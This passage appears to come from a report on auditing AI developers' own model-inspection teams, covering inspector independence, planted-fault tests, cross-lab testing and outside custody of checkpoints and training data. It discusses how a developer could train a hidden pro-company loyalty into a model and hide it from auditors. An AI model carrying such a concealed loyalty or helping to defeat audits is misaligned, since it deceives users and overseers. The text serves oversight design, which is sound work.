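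The auditor also has to ask whether the inspectors could report a problem without putting their jobs or pay at risk. It should find out who appoints the head of the team, who can dismiss that person, and whether anyone's bonus depends on a release date. Inspectors shouldn't examine controls they recently helped to build, and Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period for people who move from technical teams into audit. The auditor may learn the most by asking for an example of a finding that delayed a release or cost the company money. It should look harder at the work of a team that has never produced one, though there may have been nothing to find.

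### When the developer is the suspect

These checks test skill and routine honesty, and they work much less well when the suspect is the developer than when it is a customer, an outside attacker or the model itself. Inspectors who find all 59 planted faults could still keep quiet about one that their employer put there, or might never see it if the company keeps the relevant model or data from them.

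Suppose the auditor wants to rule out that the company has trained its model to favor the company's interests in certain conversations. The planted-fault results show that the inspectors could find such a loyalty in a customer's model, but not that anyone looked for it in the flagship model or would have reported it. The training data might reveal it, but the developer supplies the data. Questioning the model from outside probably won't reveal it, judging by the results of Lamerton and Roger. An auditor who suspects the right beneficiary has a slightly better chance, and the company is an obvious guess.

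A rival developer has the skills to inspect a system but lacks the necessary access. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from testing each other's public models with their own in-house methods. According to Anthropic, both companies used the ordinary developer interface with some safety filters relaxed, so the findings may not apply to products such as ChatGPT. Neither company is likely to let a competitor examine its weights or training data.

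The auditor's best remaining option is to reduce what the developer controls. An outside party could hold dated copies of the checkpoints and training data from the start, run some of the final training itself, and inspect the result before the developer could alter it. This would restore the trusted custody that makes the adapter's first use sound, but only from the date the outsider took over. No current arrangement with an AI developer goes this far, and the cost and security risk would be considerable.

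Without that custody, the auditor can honestly report something like this:

> The company's inspectors found 27 of the 30 faults we planted without their knowledge. We repeated 30 of their inspections and got the same results. We think they would probably notice a similar fault introduced by a customer. We could not test whether the company has hidden a fault of its own, because it controlled the weights, the training data and the inspectors.
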